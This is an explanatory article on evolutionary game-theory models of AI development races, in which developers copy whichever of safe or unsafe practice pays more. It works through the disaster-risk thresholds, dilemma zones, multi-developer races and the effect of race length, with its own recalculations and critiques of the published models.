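# Evolutionary game models of AI races among developers with unequal development speed

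## What are these models, and what does unequal speed mean in them?

Evolutionary game models of AI races are mathematical models of how safe or unsafe practices spread among competing AI developers. In each model, a population of developers either take safety precautions or skip them, and developers copy whoever earns more. Precautions take time and money, so a developer that skips them moves faster and is more likely to finish first, but it may suffer a disaster and lose what it has earned. The modellers want to know when this pressure makes unsafe development the norm, and when that norm leaves the developers themselves worse off. Most of the published models come from a group of researchers around The Anh Han of Teesside University in England, who began publishing them in 2019.

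In game theory, a game is any situation in which one party's payoff depends on what others do. Classical game theory assumes that players reason their way to the best choice, each allowing for the other's reasoning. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, doubt that even two people do this, since A would have to think about B, who is thinking about A, and so on without end. Evolutionary game theory doesn't require such reasoning. Each member of a population has a strategy, which is a rule for what to do, and gets a payoff from playing against other members. Strategies with high payoffs then become more common. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced this approach in the 1970s in biology, where a high payoff means more offspring. Among companies, it means more imitators, which only need to see who is doing well, not understand why.

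Evolutionary game theory is not an obvious fit for firms that employ people to look years ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defends the approach in general by arguing that its assumptions about rationality often suit social systems better than those of classical game theory. That defence is weaker for a handful of AI companies than for societies at large.

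### How the modellers work out which strategy spreads

Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, lists the usual methods as equations for very large populations, probability theory for finite ones, and computer simulation for players on a network. A small game with invented payoffs can illustrate all three. Two Safe developers that meet earn 5 each, and two Unsafe ones earn 3 each. When a Safe developer meets an Unsafe one, the Safe one earns 1 and the Unsafe one earns 4. No published race model uses these payoffs, and the calculations based on them here are also only illustrative.

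For a very large population the standard tool is replicator dynamics, a set of equations that Taylor and Jonker proposed in 1978. If x is the share of the population that uses a strategy, then

rate of change of x = x × (payoff of that strategy − average payoff in the population)

A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. If half the population is Safe, a Safe developer meets Safe and Unsafe rivals equally often and earns 3 on average, while an Unsafe one earns 3.5. The population average is 3.25, so the Safe share falls at a rate of 0.5 × (3 − 3.25) = −0.125 per unit of time. If 80% are Safe instead, Safe developers earn 4.2 and Unsafe ones earn 3.8, so the Safe share rises towards 100%. The tipping point is a Safe share of two-thirds. Under replicator dynamics, the "selected" state is the one the population moves towards,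 which in a game like this depends on the starting shares.

Modellers who want a single favourite in such a game use risk dominance. The risk-dominant strategy is the one that earns more when half the population plays each. Safe is therefore risk-dominant if

(Safe against Safe) + (Safe against Unsafe) > (Unsafe against Safe) + (Unsafe against Unsafe)

In the invented game 5 + 1 falls short of 4 + 3, so Unsafe is risk-dominant. Traulsen and Hauert define the same thing by starting points: the risk-dominant strategy wins from more of them, and here Unsafe wins from every start below two-thirds Safe. None of this makes Unsafe good for the population. Everyone earns 5 when all are Safe and 3 when all are Unsafe. The dilemma zone is the range of conditions in which a population settles on the action that leaves developers worse off on average, as it usually would here. (The average covers developers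 only. Harm to the public does not enter it.)

Replicator dynamics leave no room for luck. For finite populations the race models use a rule that Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, built on the Fermi function from statistical physics. Chance picks two developers. One of them compares payoffs and copies the other with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

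where β is the imitation strength. At β = 0 payoffs make no difference and copying is a coin toss. At high β a developer almost always copies a better earner and almost never a worse one. Take a Safe developer on 3 that looks at an Unsafe one on 3.5. With β = 1 it switches 62% of the time, and in the reverse comparison the Unsafe developer switches 38% of the time, so some developers move to the strategy that pays less.

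With copying alone, a population of this kind ends up all Safe or all Unsafe, because a strategy that has died out can't be copied. Modellers therefore let a developer try another strategy at random, very rarely. The newcomer's strategy usually dies out, but occasionally it takes over the whole population. The probability that it takes over is its fixation probability, which is 1 in 100 for a population of 100 if payoffs have no effect. These probabilities determine the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each uniform state, and "selected" now means the state with the largest share. In the invented game, with 100 developers and β = 0.1, a lone Unsafe newcomer is about 180 times as likely to take over a Safe population as a lone Safe newcomer is to take over an Unsafe one, and the population spends over 99% of its time all Unsafe. With β = 0.01, that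 share drops to 63%. Risk dominance identifies the favoured state in both cases, but not how strongly it is favoured.

The two tools are related but do not always agree in detail. According to *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010), the Fermi rule does not turn into the standard replicator equation even when the population is so large that chance averages out. With only two strategies, both give the same direction of change at every point, but the pace differs.

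Both tools assume that every developer can meet every other. In a network simulation, a developer races against and copies only the developers it is linked to. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) have each developer play all its neighbours and add up the payoffs. A randomly chosen developer then compares its total with that of a random neighbour and applies the Fermi rule. For example, with the invented payoffs, a Safe developer with ten rivals, five of each kind, collects 30, or 3 per race. One of its Unsafe rivals has two links, to the Safe developer and to another Unsafe one, and collects 7, or 3.5 per race. The Unsafe developer does better per race, but when it compares totals with the Safe developer at β = 1, it is almost certain to switch to Safe. In such a simulation, "selected" refers to an average. On the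 most uneven networks, Cimpeanu and colleagues average the last 1,000 steps of 25 runs on each of ten networks.

### The idealised race

The research programme began with a 2019 agenda by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*. They observed that researchers had modelled climate disaster and nuclear war at length but had hardly modelled a race for AI. They discussed one earlier formal model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in which teams skimp on safety to finish first, and objected that it left out how teams adapt over time. They proposed using an evolutionary game and sketched a first version with two teams. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) developed that sketch into the base model that later papers reuse.

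In the base model, two developers race towards a goal such as supremacy in some field of AI. In each round, each developer chooses to be Safe or Unsafe. A Safe developer follows safety precautions, pays a cost c and advances one step. An Unsafe developer skips the precautions, pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1 and usually set to 1.5. The two also share a market income b each round in proportion to their speeds, so if b is 4 and s is 1.5, an Unsafe developer gets 2.4 and its Safe rival gets 1.6. The first to finish wins a prize B, which the developers split if they finish together. The race length W is the number of rounds a Safe developer needs to finish, so an Unsafe developer needs W/s. Han and colleagues set B at 10,000 and compare races of 100 rounds, in which the prize outweighs all other payoffs, with races of a million rounds, in which the accumulated market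 income outweighs the rest.

A developer that plays Unsafe faces two risks. In any round, outsiders may discover the unsafe play, with a probability called the detection chance, and the developer then earns nothing in that round. A disaster may also wipe out everything the developer has earned. The disaster risk is p for a developer that always plays Unsafe and proportionally lower for one that does so part of the time. In the main model, only the developer that has the disaster loses its earnings, but a supplement to the model spreads the loss to the other developers.

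A strategy specifies a developer's actions throughout the race. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change their action, while Conditionally Safe starts Safe and then copies the opponent's last action. The 100 developers in the population race in pairs, and their average payoffs from these races determine who copies whose strategy. Han and colleagues treat races among larger groups separately.

### Four meanings of unequal speed

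The terms "faster" and "slower" developer have different meanings in different papers. Two imaginary developers, Aspen and Birch, can illustrate the differences. Their goal is 60 steps away, and the speed gain is 1.5.

A developer can gain speed by skipping safety. If Aspen and Birch both play Safe, each needs 60 rounds. If only Birch switches to Unsafe, it needs 40 and takes the prize. Aspen can do the same, which makes their speeds equal again. When Han and colleagues plot the base model's results against development speed, they are varying how much time safety takes, which is the same for every developer in the population. A finding that "more speed" favours Unsafe play therefore means that Unsafe play is favoured when safety takes longer. It doesn't show whether well-funded developers behave worse than poor ones.

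Others can also raise or lower a developer's speed. Suppose Aspen stays Safe and punishes Birch for playing Unsafe, perhaps by reporting it or refusing to share knowledge, and this slows each of them by half a step per round. Birch falls from 1.5 steps per round to 1 and needs about 60 rounds to finish. Aspen falls to half a step and needs about 120. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) study punishments of this kind in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, along with rewards by which one Safe developer speeds up another but slows itself down. In a supplement, Cimpeanu and colleagues "accelerate" well-connected developers that are committed to safety. They add a bonus to each such developer's payoff, equal to the prize income per round of a winner at double speed, but the developer does not cover more steps.

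A lead can build up during play. If Aspen plays Safe and Birch plays Unsafe for ten rounds, Aspen covers 10 steps and Birch covers 15. If Birch then returns to Safe, both move at the same speed, but Birch is still five steps ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) puts pairs of people into a race like this. The race lasts at least five rounds and then stops at random, and the prize goes to whoever has made more progress. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the same game to language models, with two to five players. People and language models can see who is ahead. In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, each strategy either repeats one action or reacts to the opponent's last one, regardless of who is ahead, so we can learn much less about responses to a lead from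 the model than from the experiment.

One developer also gains a lead in the base model when Conditionally Safe meets Always Unsafe. Both move at 1.5 steps per round from the second round on, but the Unsafe developer keeps the half step it gained in the first round, and that lead wins it the whole prize. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts had already seen this effect in their sketch, where reciprocal strategies lost because they were nice at the start.

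Finally, one developer may be faster regardless of what either chooses. Suppose Aspen has more computing power and better staff, and moves twice as fast as Birch when both make the same safety choice, so the speed gap, r, is 2. Aspen then finishes in 30 rounds playing Safe, while Birch takes 40 even when playing Unsafe. This is probably what most people have in mind when they hear of a fast developer and a slow one, but evolutionary models barely address it. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts raised it in 2019. They noted that a large team might be quicker with precautions than a small team without them, and guessed that strong teams would spend more on safety while weak ones would cut it to catch up. They left the matter to future models, and no later evolutionary model appears to have taken it up. A fixed gap also fits poorly with the copying rule, because Birch can copy Aspen's safety habits but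 not its speed.

Some models in which developers do not copy each other include fixed differences between them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower with a different research capacity, and calculates how long the follower needs to catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximising firms choose their speed at every date, and each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a lead accumulates there too. Both models assume that the players look ahead, and their results do not apply to a population of imitators.

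| Work | What makes one developer faster | How the result comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, base model | Skipping safety | Fermi rule, everyone meets everyone |
| Cimpeanu and colleagues, main results | Skipping safety | Fermi rule on a network |
| Cimpeanu and colleagues, supplement | Skipping safety, plus an outside bonus for some Safe developers | Fermi rule on a network |
| Han and colleagues, incentives | Skipping safety, plus speed that Safe rivals add or remove | Fermi rule, everyone meets everyone |
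| Fernández Domingos and Han | Skipping safety, with the extra steps adding up to a lead | Human choices; separately, the Fermi rule |
| Pham and colleagues | Skipping safety, with the extra steps adding up to a lead | Choices by language models |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | A fixed difference in research capacity | Foresight, no copying |

### Speed of development and speed of copying

How fast a developer builds AI is separate from how often it changes strategy. A developer playing Conditionally Safe may switch between Safe and Unsafe many times within a race without changing strategy. A developer changes strategy by copying another, and in the base model they compare payoffs averaged over a complete race. The developer that gets to reconsider is chosen at random, so if Aspen doubles its development speed, it does not reconsider twice as often.

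How quickly a strategy spreads by copying depends on the imitation strength, the population size and the payoffs. Traulsen and Hauert measure this by the fixation time, the average number of steps until one strategy has taken over. Where two strategies tend to coexist, the fixation time grows exponentially with population size. A stationary distribution gives only shares of time over an indefinitely long run, so "Always Unsafe is selected" could describe a takeover after a few hundred comparisons or after many millions. Repeated copying is also hard to apply to the event that motivated this research, a race to the first general AI. Companies may race many times to build chatbots or driving software and learn from one another's results, but the race to general AI would happen once, and its entrants would have no earlier winner to copy.

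## When does the speed gained by skipping safety make unsafe development spread?

In a short race for a large prize, Unsafe play spreads through the base model's population unless disaster is very likely. At the usual speed gain of 1.5, it spreads even if playing Unsafe makes a developer lose everything in three races out of four. This result follows from four payoffs that can be worked out by hand.

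### The four payoffs

Han and colleagues measure what a developer earns per round, averaged over its race. In their standard example of a short race, safety costs 1 per round (c), the market pays 4 per round (b) and the speed gain (s) is 1.5. The prize (B) is 10,000 and a Safe developer needs 100 rounds (W) to win it. Averaged over those 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the market income. Suppose for now that nobody detects Unsafe play.

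Two Always Safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and split the prize, so each gets 5,000, or 50 per round. Each also gets 2 per round, which is half the market income, and pays 1 per round for safety, for a total of 51 per round.

If one of the two developers is Always Unsafe, it finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize of 10,000. The model measures payoffs per round, so finishing sooner makes the same prize worth more, in this case 150 per round. The Unsafe developer also gets 2.4 per round in market income, for a total of 152.4, but it keeps this only with probability 1 − p, the chance that it avoids disaster. The Safe developer gets no prize and is left with 0.6 per round, which is its market income of 1.6 minus the safety cost of 1.

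Two Always Unsafe developers finish together after 67 rounds. Each earns 77 per round, made up of 75 from its half of the prize and 2 from market income, and again keeps the total with probability 1 − p.

| Payoff to | against Always Safe | against Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) = 152.4 × (1 − p) | (1 − p) × (sB/(2W) + b/2) = 77 × (1 − p) |

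The prize accounts for nearly all of this. If a regulator paid the entire cost of safety, each Safe payoff would rise by only 1. Detection also has little effect, because a developer caught playing Unsafe loses its market income for that round but stays in the race. With a detection chance of one half, the payoffs in the table become 51, 1.8, 151.2 × (1 − p) and 76.5 × (1 − p). Han and colleagues also tried a harsher rule, under which a developer that is caught loses its market income for many later rounds too. Their results for short races did not change, because the developer could still win the prize.

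### Two thresholds and three zones

Two comparisons matter, and they have different answers. One is whether developers earn more when all are Safe than when all are Unsafe. From the table, they do if

51 > 77 × (1 − p)

which means a disaster risk above 0.34. Han and colleagues simplify this by ignoring everything except the prize. Both sides then contain B/(2W), which cancels, and the condition becomes

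p > 1 − 1/s

or p > 0.33 at a speed gain of 1.5. All-Unsafe races deliver the prize 1.5 times as fast, so a disaster has to destroy at least a third of the winnings before the extra speed stops paying.

The other comparison is which strategy the population tends to adopt. Safe is risk-dominant if its two payoffs add up to more than the two Unsafe payoffs:

51 + 0.6 > (152.4 + 77) × (1 − p)

This requires a disaster risk above 0.775. With only the prize counted, Safe wins half a prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. Unsafe wins a whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, which makes three halves, each worth s times as much per round. The condition is therefore

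p > 1 − 1/(3s)

or p > 0.78. Adding Conditionally Safe to the population leaves this threshold where it is, because a developer that starts Safe against an Unsafe rival never makes up the lost half step.

Han and colleagues divide short races into three zones at these thresholds:

- In the *innovation zone*, p is below 1 − 1/s. Unsafe spreads, and developers earn more that way. At p = 0.2 they average 61.6 when all are Unsafe and 51 when all are Safe.
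- In the *dilemma zone*, p lies between the two thresholds. Unsafe still spreads, but developers would earn more if all were Safe. At p = 0.6 an all-Unsafe population averages 30.8, which is 40% less than the 51 it could have had.
- In the *compliance zone*, p is above 1 − 1/(3s). Safe is selected and also pays more.

They conclude that regulators should enforce safety only in the dilemma zone, because enforcement would add little in the compliance zone and would remove the gains from speed in the innovation zone.

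The advice about the innovation zone is hard to accept as it stands, because the lower threshold marks only when developers as a group would want safety rules for themselves, not when the public should want them. At p = 0.3, developers in the model earn 53.9 per round if all are Unsafe and 51 if all are Safe, a gain of 6% that comes with a 30% chance of disaster for each developer. Suppose that every disaster also caused the public a loss equivalent to 10 per round, about a fifth of what a Safe developer earns. By a calculation that is not in the paper, the public would then lose 3 per developer on average, slightly more than the 2.9 that each developer gains.

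A later model gives results compatible with the upper threshold of 0.78. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed a shorter race with a smaller prize and four strategies, at disaster risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Always Unsafe did best at 0.1 and Conditionally Safe at 0.9. At 0.6, according to Pham and colleagues, the most common strategy was one that starts Unsafe and then copies its opponent, so two developers using it play Unsafe throughout. The switch to Safe play therefore lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. This is only a loose test of the 0.78 threshold, since the rules on who suffers a disaster also differ.

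### Does it matter how much faster Unsafe play is?

The thresholds depend on the speed gain as follows.

| Speed gain (s) | All-Safe pays developers more if p is above | Safe is risk-dominant if p is above | Width of the dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

In this model, a larger speed gain raises both thresholds, so Unsafe spreads under a wider range of risks. The lower threshold rises much more than the upper one, so the dilemma zone between them narrows, which is easy to miss if one looks only at how often developers play Unsafe. At a disaster risk of 0.5, for example, Unsafe spreads at all three speed gains. It leaves developers worse off at 1.2 and 1.5, but better off at 3 because the prize arrives so much sooner.

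The upper threshold is high even when the speed gain is tiny, because the formula 1 − 1/(3s) approaches two-thirds as s approaches 1. A developer that is 1% faster finishes a 100-round race one round early and takes the entire prize. If skipping safety saved money but no time, the two developers would tie and share the prize. Han and colleagues do not discuss that case, but reworking the payoffs for it gives a threshold of only about 0.02. The first 1% of extra speed thus raises the threshold from about 0.02 to 0.67, and going from 1% faster to three times as fast raises it to 0.89.

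The pressure to play Unsafe comes mostly from the rule that the first to finish takes everything. That rule might suit a race whose winner can shut out its rivals, but it seems a poor description of a market where a company that launches a week late still finds customers. In such a market, I expect the size of the speed gain to matter far more than it does in this model.

The table also holds the disaster risk, p, fixed while the speed gain changes. A developer that gains more speed by skipping more precautions would presumably also run a higher risk, but the model does not specify how the two are linked.

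### What happens to the prize after a disaster?

In the payoff table, a Safe developer that meets an Unsafe one gets 0.6 whether or not the Unsafe one has a disaster, so nobody gets the prize if the winner is ruined. This is an odd assumption for a disaster that is supposed to hurt only the developer that caused it. If a company collapsed after a scandal over an unsafe product, we would expect its competitor to take over the market.

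This assumption matters a great deal. The figures below are new calculations for a different rule, under which a surviving rival takes the whole prize and, when two Unsafe developers race, their disasters are independent. They count only the prize, at a speed gain of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.7.

| Payoff to | against Always Safe | against Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 50 | 70 |
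| Always Unsafe | 45 | 38 |

Safe now earns more than Unsafe against either kind of rival, because a safe developer often gets the prize when an unsafe rival suffers a disaster. Safe would therefore spread from any starting share, and this holds at every disaster risk above two-thirds. Under the published rule, a risk of 0.7 lies in the dilemma zone, and selection favors Unsafe.

The published rule makes more sense if the disaster is a catastrophe that leaves no prize for a rival to win, but then others should suffer too. Han and colleagues do examine shared disasters, in which a Safe rival loses part or all of its earnings along with the Unsafe developer. The thresholds for short races stay the same, since a Safe developer that has lost the race has only 0.6 left to lose. In their version, however, two Unsafe developers are still unaffected by each other's disasters. If either could ruin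 both, each would keep its earnings with probability (1 − p)². By the same kind of prize-only calculation, the dilemma zone at a speed gain of 1.5 would then run from p = 0.18 to 0.71 instead of from 0.33 to 0.78, and would take in much of the zone the model classifies as beneficial innovation.

The right rule depends on the kind of disaster being modelled. The published rule, with an upper threshold of 0.78, makes Unsafe play spread under a wider range of risks than either alternative. The threshold would be 0.71 if either Unsafe developer could ruin both and, again counting only the prize, about 0.59 if a surviving rival took the prize.

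### Where the population starts

Unlike risk dominance, replicator dynamics take the starting shares into account. Han and colleagues work with finite populations, so the solution below is a new calculation from their payoffs. It counts only the prize and again uses their rule that nobody inherits it.

Let x be the Safe share of the population, and measure payoffs in units of B/W, the prize per round for a Safe winner. Let

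q = (1 − p) × s

which is what an Unsafe developer earns on average against a Safe one. A Safe developer meets a Safe rival with probability x and then gets half a prize, so it earns x/2. An Unsafe developer earns q against a Safe rival and q/2 against an Unsafe one, which averages q(1 + x)/2. The replicator equation becomes

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × ½ × [(1 − q)x − q]

The Safe share grows when the term in square brackets is positive, that is, when

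x > q/(1 − q)

*Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, a review by Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), gives a general formula for two-strategy games that yields the same tipping point.

If q is above one half, the tipping point would be above 100%, so Unsafe takes over from any mixed start. At a speed gain of 1.5, this happens whenever the disaster risk is below two-thirds. At higher risks, Safe can spread only if enough developers are already Safe. At p = 0.7, q is 0.45 and the tipping point is 0.45/0.55, or 82%. It falls to 43% at p = 0.8 and 18% at p = 0.9.

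The dilemma zone therefore contains two different problems. Between disaster risks of 0.33 and 0.67, a single Unsafe developer in an otherwise Safe population earns more than its rivals, and others copy it, so safety would need permanent enforcement. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a Safe population can resist a few Unsafe newcomers but is vulnerable to a larger group. A temporary intervention that moved enough developers to Safe could therefore be sufficient. In general, the boundary between these ranges is p = 1 − 1/(2s).

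An all-Unsafe population is much harder to shift. A lone Safe developer loses every race and gets no prize, while its Unsafe rivals have a positive expected payoff unless disaster is certain. The Safe developer still earns 0.6 from the market, but this exceeds its rivals' expected payoff of 77 × (1 − p) only if the disaster risk, p, is above 99%. Below that, if everyone starts Unsafe, replicator dynamics keep everyone Unsafe, even well inside the compliance zone.

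Safe can still be "selected" there because, in a finite population, chance can carry developers past the tipping point. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* compares this to random knocks pushing a particle over an energy barrier. The stationary distribution depends on which of the two barriers is lower, but both can be very high. The next table uses the payoffs and takeover formula from Han and colleagues, with 100 developers, an imitation strength of 0.1 and no detection. The results are again new calculations.

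| Disaster risk | Safe share needed for Safe to spread (prize only) | Chance that one Unsafe newcomer takes over an all-Safe population | Chance that one Safe newcomer takes over an all-Unsafe population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Safe never spreads | 65% | practically zero |
| 0.7 | 82% | 1 in 1,100 | practically zero |
| 0.8 | 43% | 1 in 10²⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 0.9 | 18% | practically zero | 1 in 6,600 |

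At a disaster risk of 0.8, Safe newcomers are tens of billions of times as likely to take over as Unsafe ones, so the stationary distribution is almost entirely Safe. But a Safe newcomer takes over an all-Unsafe population only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If one arrived every day, the change would take about three trillion years. In practice, developers would keep the strategy they started with.

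Weaker imitation lowers the barriers to takeover. With an imitation strength of 0.01, which Han and colleagues also tried, a Safe newcomer's chance of taking over at p = 0.8 rises to about 1 in 1,000, still below the 1 in 100 it would have if payoffs made no difference. An Unsafe newcomer's chance is lower, at about 1 in 13,000. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* uses the term bistable for a population like this, in which a newcomer of either kind does worse than it would by luck.

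Gokhale and Traulsen describe the one-third rule, a stricter standard than risk dominance. In a large population with weak imitation, a newcomer's strategy is more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone if its tipping point is below one-third. For Safe, this requires q below one quarter, or equivalently a disaster risk above 1 − 1/(4s). At a speed gain of 1.5, that threshold is 0.83, compared with 0.78 for risk dominance. Between those two values, Safe is more likely to take over from Unsafe than the reverse, but a single Safe developer's strategy is still less likely to take over than it would be by chance alone.

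An all-Unsafe population is more secure in some versions of the race than in others. In Fernández Domingos and Han's model, only a developer that finishes first or ties for first can have a disaster, and one that finishes behind keeps its market income. Conditionally Safe is then the only equilibrium at a disaster risk of 0.9, so an all-Unsafe population could not last. In the base model, Unsafe play is nearly permanent because the prize is large and the losers have almost nothing.

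### Races among more than two developers

The races described so far have two developers each. In their supplement, Han and colleagues draw groups of N developers from the population, and each group races for one prize.

The lower threshold does not move. When everyone makes the same choice, everyone gets an Nth of the prize, so all-Safe pays more than all-Unsafe if p is above 1 − 1/s, as before. The upper threshold rises to

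p > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)

where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. With two developers, H_N is 1.5 and N × H_N is 3, which gives the earlier formula. With five, H_N is about 2.28, and at a speed gain of 1.5 the threshold is 0.94. The dilemma zone then extends from 0.33 to 0.94.

The formula comes from adding up each strategy's winnings over all possible groups. A Safe developer wins only if the whole group is Safe, and it then gets 1/N of the prize. An Unsafe developer always wins a share, which is the whole prize if it is the only Unsafe member, half if there are two, and so on down to 1/N, so its winnings add up to H_N. Multiplying this Unsafe total by s for the faster finish and by 1 − p for the chance of keeping the prize gives the condition 1/N > (1 − p) × s × H_N, which rearranges to the threshold.

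A single Unsafe developer deprives every Safe developer in the group of the prize. Suppose 80% of the population is Safe. In a two-developer race, a Safe developer has an 80% chance of meeting a Safe rival. In a five-developer race, all four rivals must be Safe for a Safe developer to share the prize, and the chance of that is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Even then, the five developers split the prize. The reward for being the only Unsafe developer is still the whole prize, however many others there are.

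More competitors also mean more emphasis on speed in other kinds of model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year, using a model in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This gives the result some support outside the base model, where it depends heavily on the prize going only to the fastest.

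Han and colleagues' published threshold is based on comparing takeover chances, and it also has a weaker meaning in larger groups. For two developers, this comparison favours the same strategy as asking which one earns more in a half-and-half population, or which one wins from more starting shares. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* points out that such criteria can disagree when there are more than two players, and gives an example in which the risk-dominant strategy wins from fewer starting shares.

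The AI race turns out to be a case of this disagreement. Repeating the replicator calculation for N developers, again with only the prize counted, shows that Safe grows when

x^(N−1) > q × (1 + x + x² + … + x^(N−1))

Gokhale and Traulsen note that games with many players can have several points at which two strategies earn the same payoff. This game has at most one such point, and only if q is below 1/N. The table gives its position for a disaster risk of 0.95 and a speed gain of 1.5.

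| Developers in each race | Published threshold for Safe to be selected | Safe share needed for Safe to spread at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 94% |

With five developers, a disaster risk of 0.95 is just inside the compliance zone, so selection favors Safe in the finite-population method. Under replicator dynamics, however, Safe spreads only once two-thirds of the population is Safe. The results differ because a strategy's chance of taking over a finite population depends on how much more or less it earns than the other at each population share, not only on which strategy earns more. Safe developers earn much more than Unsafe ones when nearly everyone is Safe, and only slightly less when nearly everyone is Unsafe. In an evenly split population, Safe would earn more only if the disaster risk exceeded about 0.98.

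## How does the time to the prize change the effect of speed?

In a short race, a developer skips safety to win the prize. In a long race, the prize matters little, and extra speed brings only a larger share of the market income in each round. Han and colleagues call these the early and late regimes. The prize per round (B/W) is far above the market income per round (b) in the early regime and far below it in the late one. With their usual values of B = 10,000 and b = 4, the prize per round equals the market income when the race lasts 2,500 rounds.

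Ignoring disasters, an Unsafe developer racing a Safe one at a speed gain of 1.5 earns 152.4 per round in a 100-round race, including 150 from the prize. In a million-round race, the prize adds only 0.015 per round to its market income of 2.4. Playing Safe in the longer race would earn it about 1 per round, so skipping safety gains it 1.4. Only 0.4 of that gain comes from speed, and the other 1 is the money it saves on precautions.

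Speed adds almost nothing for the developers as a group in a long race. The market pays 4 per round however fast they move, so two Unsafe developers get 2 each, the same as two Safe developers before the cost of safety. In a short race, an all-Unsafe population collects its prizes 1.5 times as fast as an all-Safe one.

### The thresholds at four race lengths

The zones for short races came from formulas that count only the prize. The supplement to Han and colleagues' paper also gives exact conditions that hold at any race length. Without detection, developers earn more when all are Safe if

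B/(2W) + b/2 − c > (1 − p) × (sB/(2W) + b/2)

and Always Safe is risk-dominant against Always Unsafe if

B/(2W) + b/2 + b/(s + 1) − 2c > (1 − p) × (3sB/(2W) + sb/(s + 1) + b/2)

The thresholds below are new calculations from these conditions, at a speed gain of 1.5.

| Race length (W) | Prize per round (B/W) | All-Safe pays developers more if p is above | Always Safe is risk-dominant if p is above |
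|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Making the race 10,000 times as long lowers the disaster risk above which selection favours Always Safe only from 0.78 to 0.64. The dilemma zone shrinks from both ends but doesn't disappear. Han and colleagues use a disaster risk of 0.6 to illustrate the importance of timing. At that risk, Always Unsafe dominates short races and the safer strategies do better in long ones. Timing alone can't explain that reversal, because 0.6 is still below 0.64, so it also requires detection or a strategy that responds to its rival.

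Race length has a much larger effect on whether Safe can spread when it is rare. In a 100-round race, a lone Safe developer earns more than its Unsafe rivals only if the disaster risk is above 0.99, but in a million-round race a risk of about 0.70 is enough. Above that level, Safe spreads from any starting share, so the nearly permanent Unsafe populations of short races can't persist.

### Long races and small prizes

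In both conditions, W appears only as part of B/W, the prize per round. A million-round race for a prize of 100 million therefore has the same thresholds as a 100-round race for a prize of 10,000. "Early" and "late" describe how large the prize per round is compared with the market income, and a long wait is only one reason it might be small.

The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an account of the simulations for general readers, concludes that the races due to end soonest need regulation most, but that follows only if the prizes are of similar size. Han (2023) contrasts self-driving cars that are safer than the average driver, which seemed fairly close, with AI that can do anything humans do, which would "probably take very long". Many researchers would now dispute the second forecast. Even if it were right, the first company to build such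 an AI might win so much that the race would belong to the early regime.

The comparison also holds the disaster risk p fixed as the race gets longer. Because p is the risk over the whole race, the risk per Unsafe round is then far lower in a long race. A disaster risk of 0.6 in a 100-round race, which an Unsafe developer finishes in 67 rounds, is about 1.4% per round. If that rate stayed the same in a 1,000-round race, an Unsafe developer would have about one chance in 10,000 of avoiding disaster, and safety would easily be the better choice. The published comparison therefore suits a danger that arises once, such as when a company releases the finished product, much better than accidents that can happen in any month of development.

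### Why reciprocity helps only in long races

Conditionally Safe behaves like Always Safe against a Safe rival, but plays Unsafe from the second round on against Always Unsafe. These are the payoffs per round in a very long race without detection, leaving out the tiny prize.

| Payoff to | against Always Safe | against Always Unsafe | against Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
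| Always Unsafe | 2.4 × (1 − p) | 2 × (1 − p) | 2 × (1 − p) |
| Conditionally Safe | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A developer that copies an Unsafe rival earns 2 per round instead of 0.6 and holds the rival to 2 instead of 2.4. In a 100-round race, copying gains it almost 1.4 per round, but it still loses a prize worth far more because it fell half a step behind in the first round. Conditionally Safe is risk-dominant against Always Unsafe above a disaster risk of 0.77 in a 100-round race, barely lower than the 0.78 for Always Safe. The threshold for Conditionally Safe falls to 0.70 at 1,000 rounds, 0.44 at 10,000 and 0.25 at a million.

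Han and colleagues write that regulators need to know only whether a race is early or late, not its exact timing. That seems too optimistic for races lasting between 1,000 and 10,000 rounds, where the threshold for Conditionally Safe drops by more than a third.

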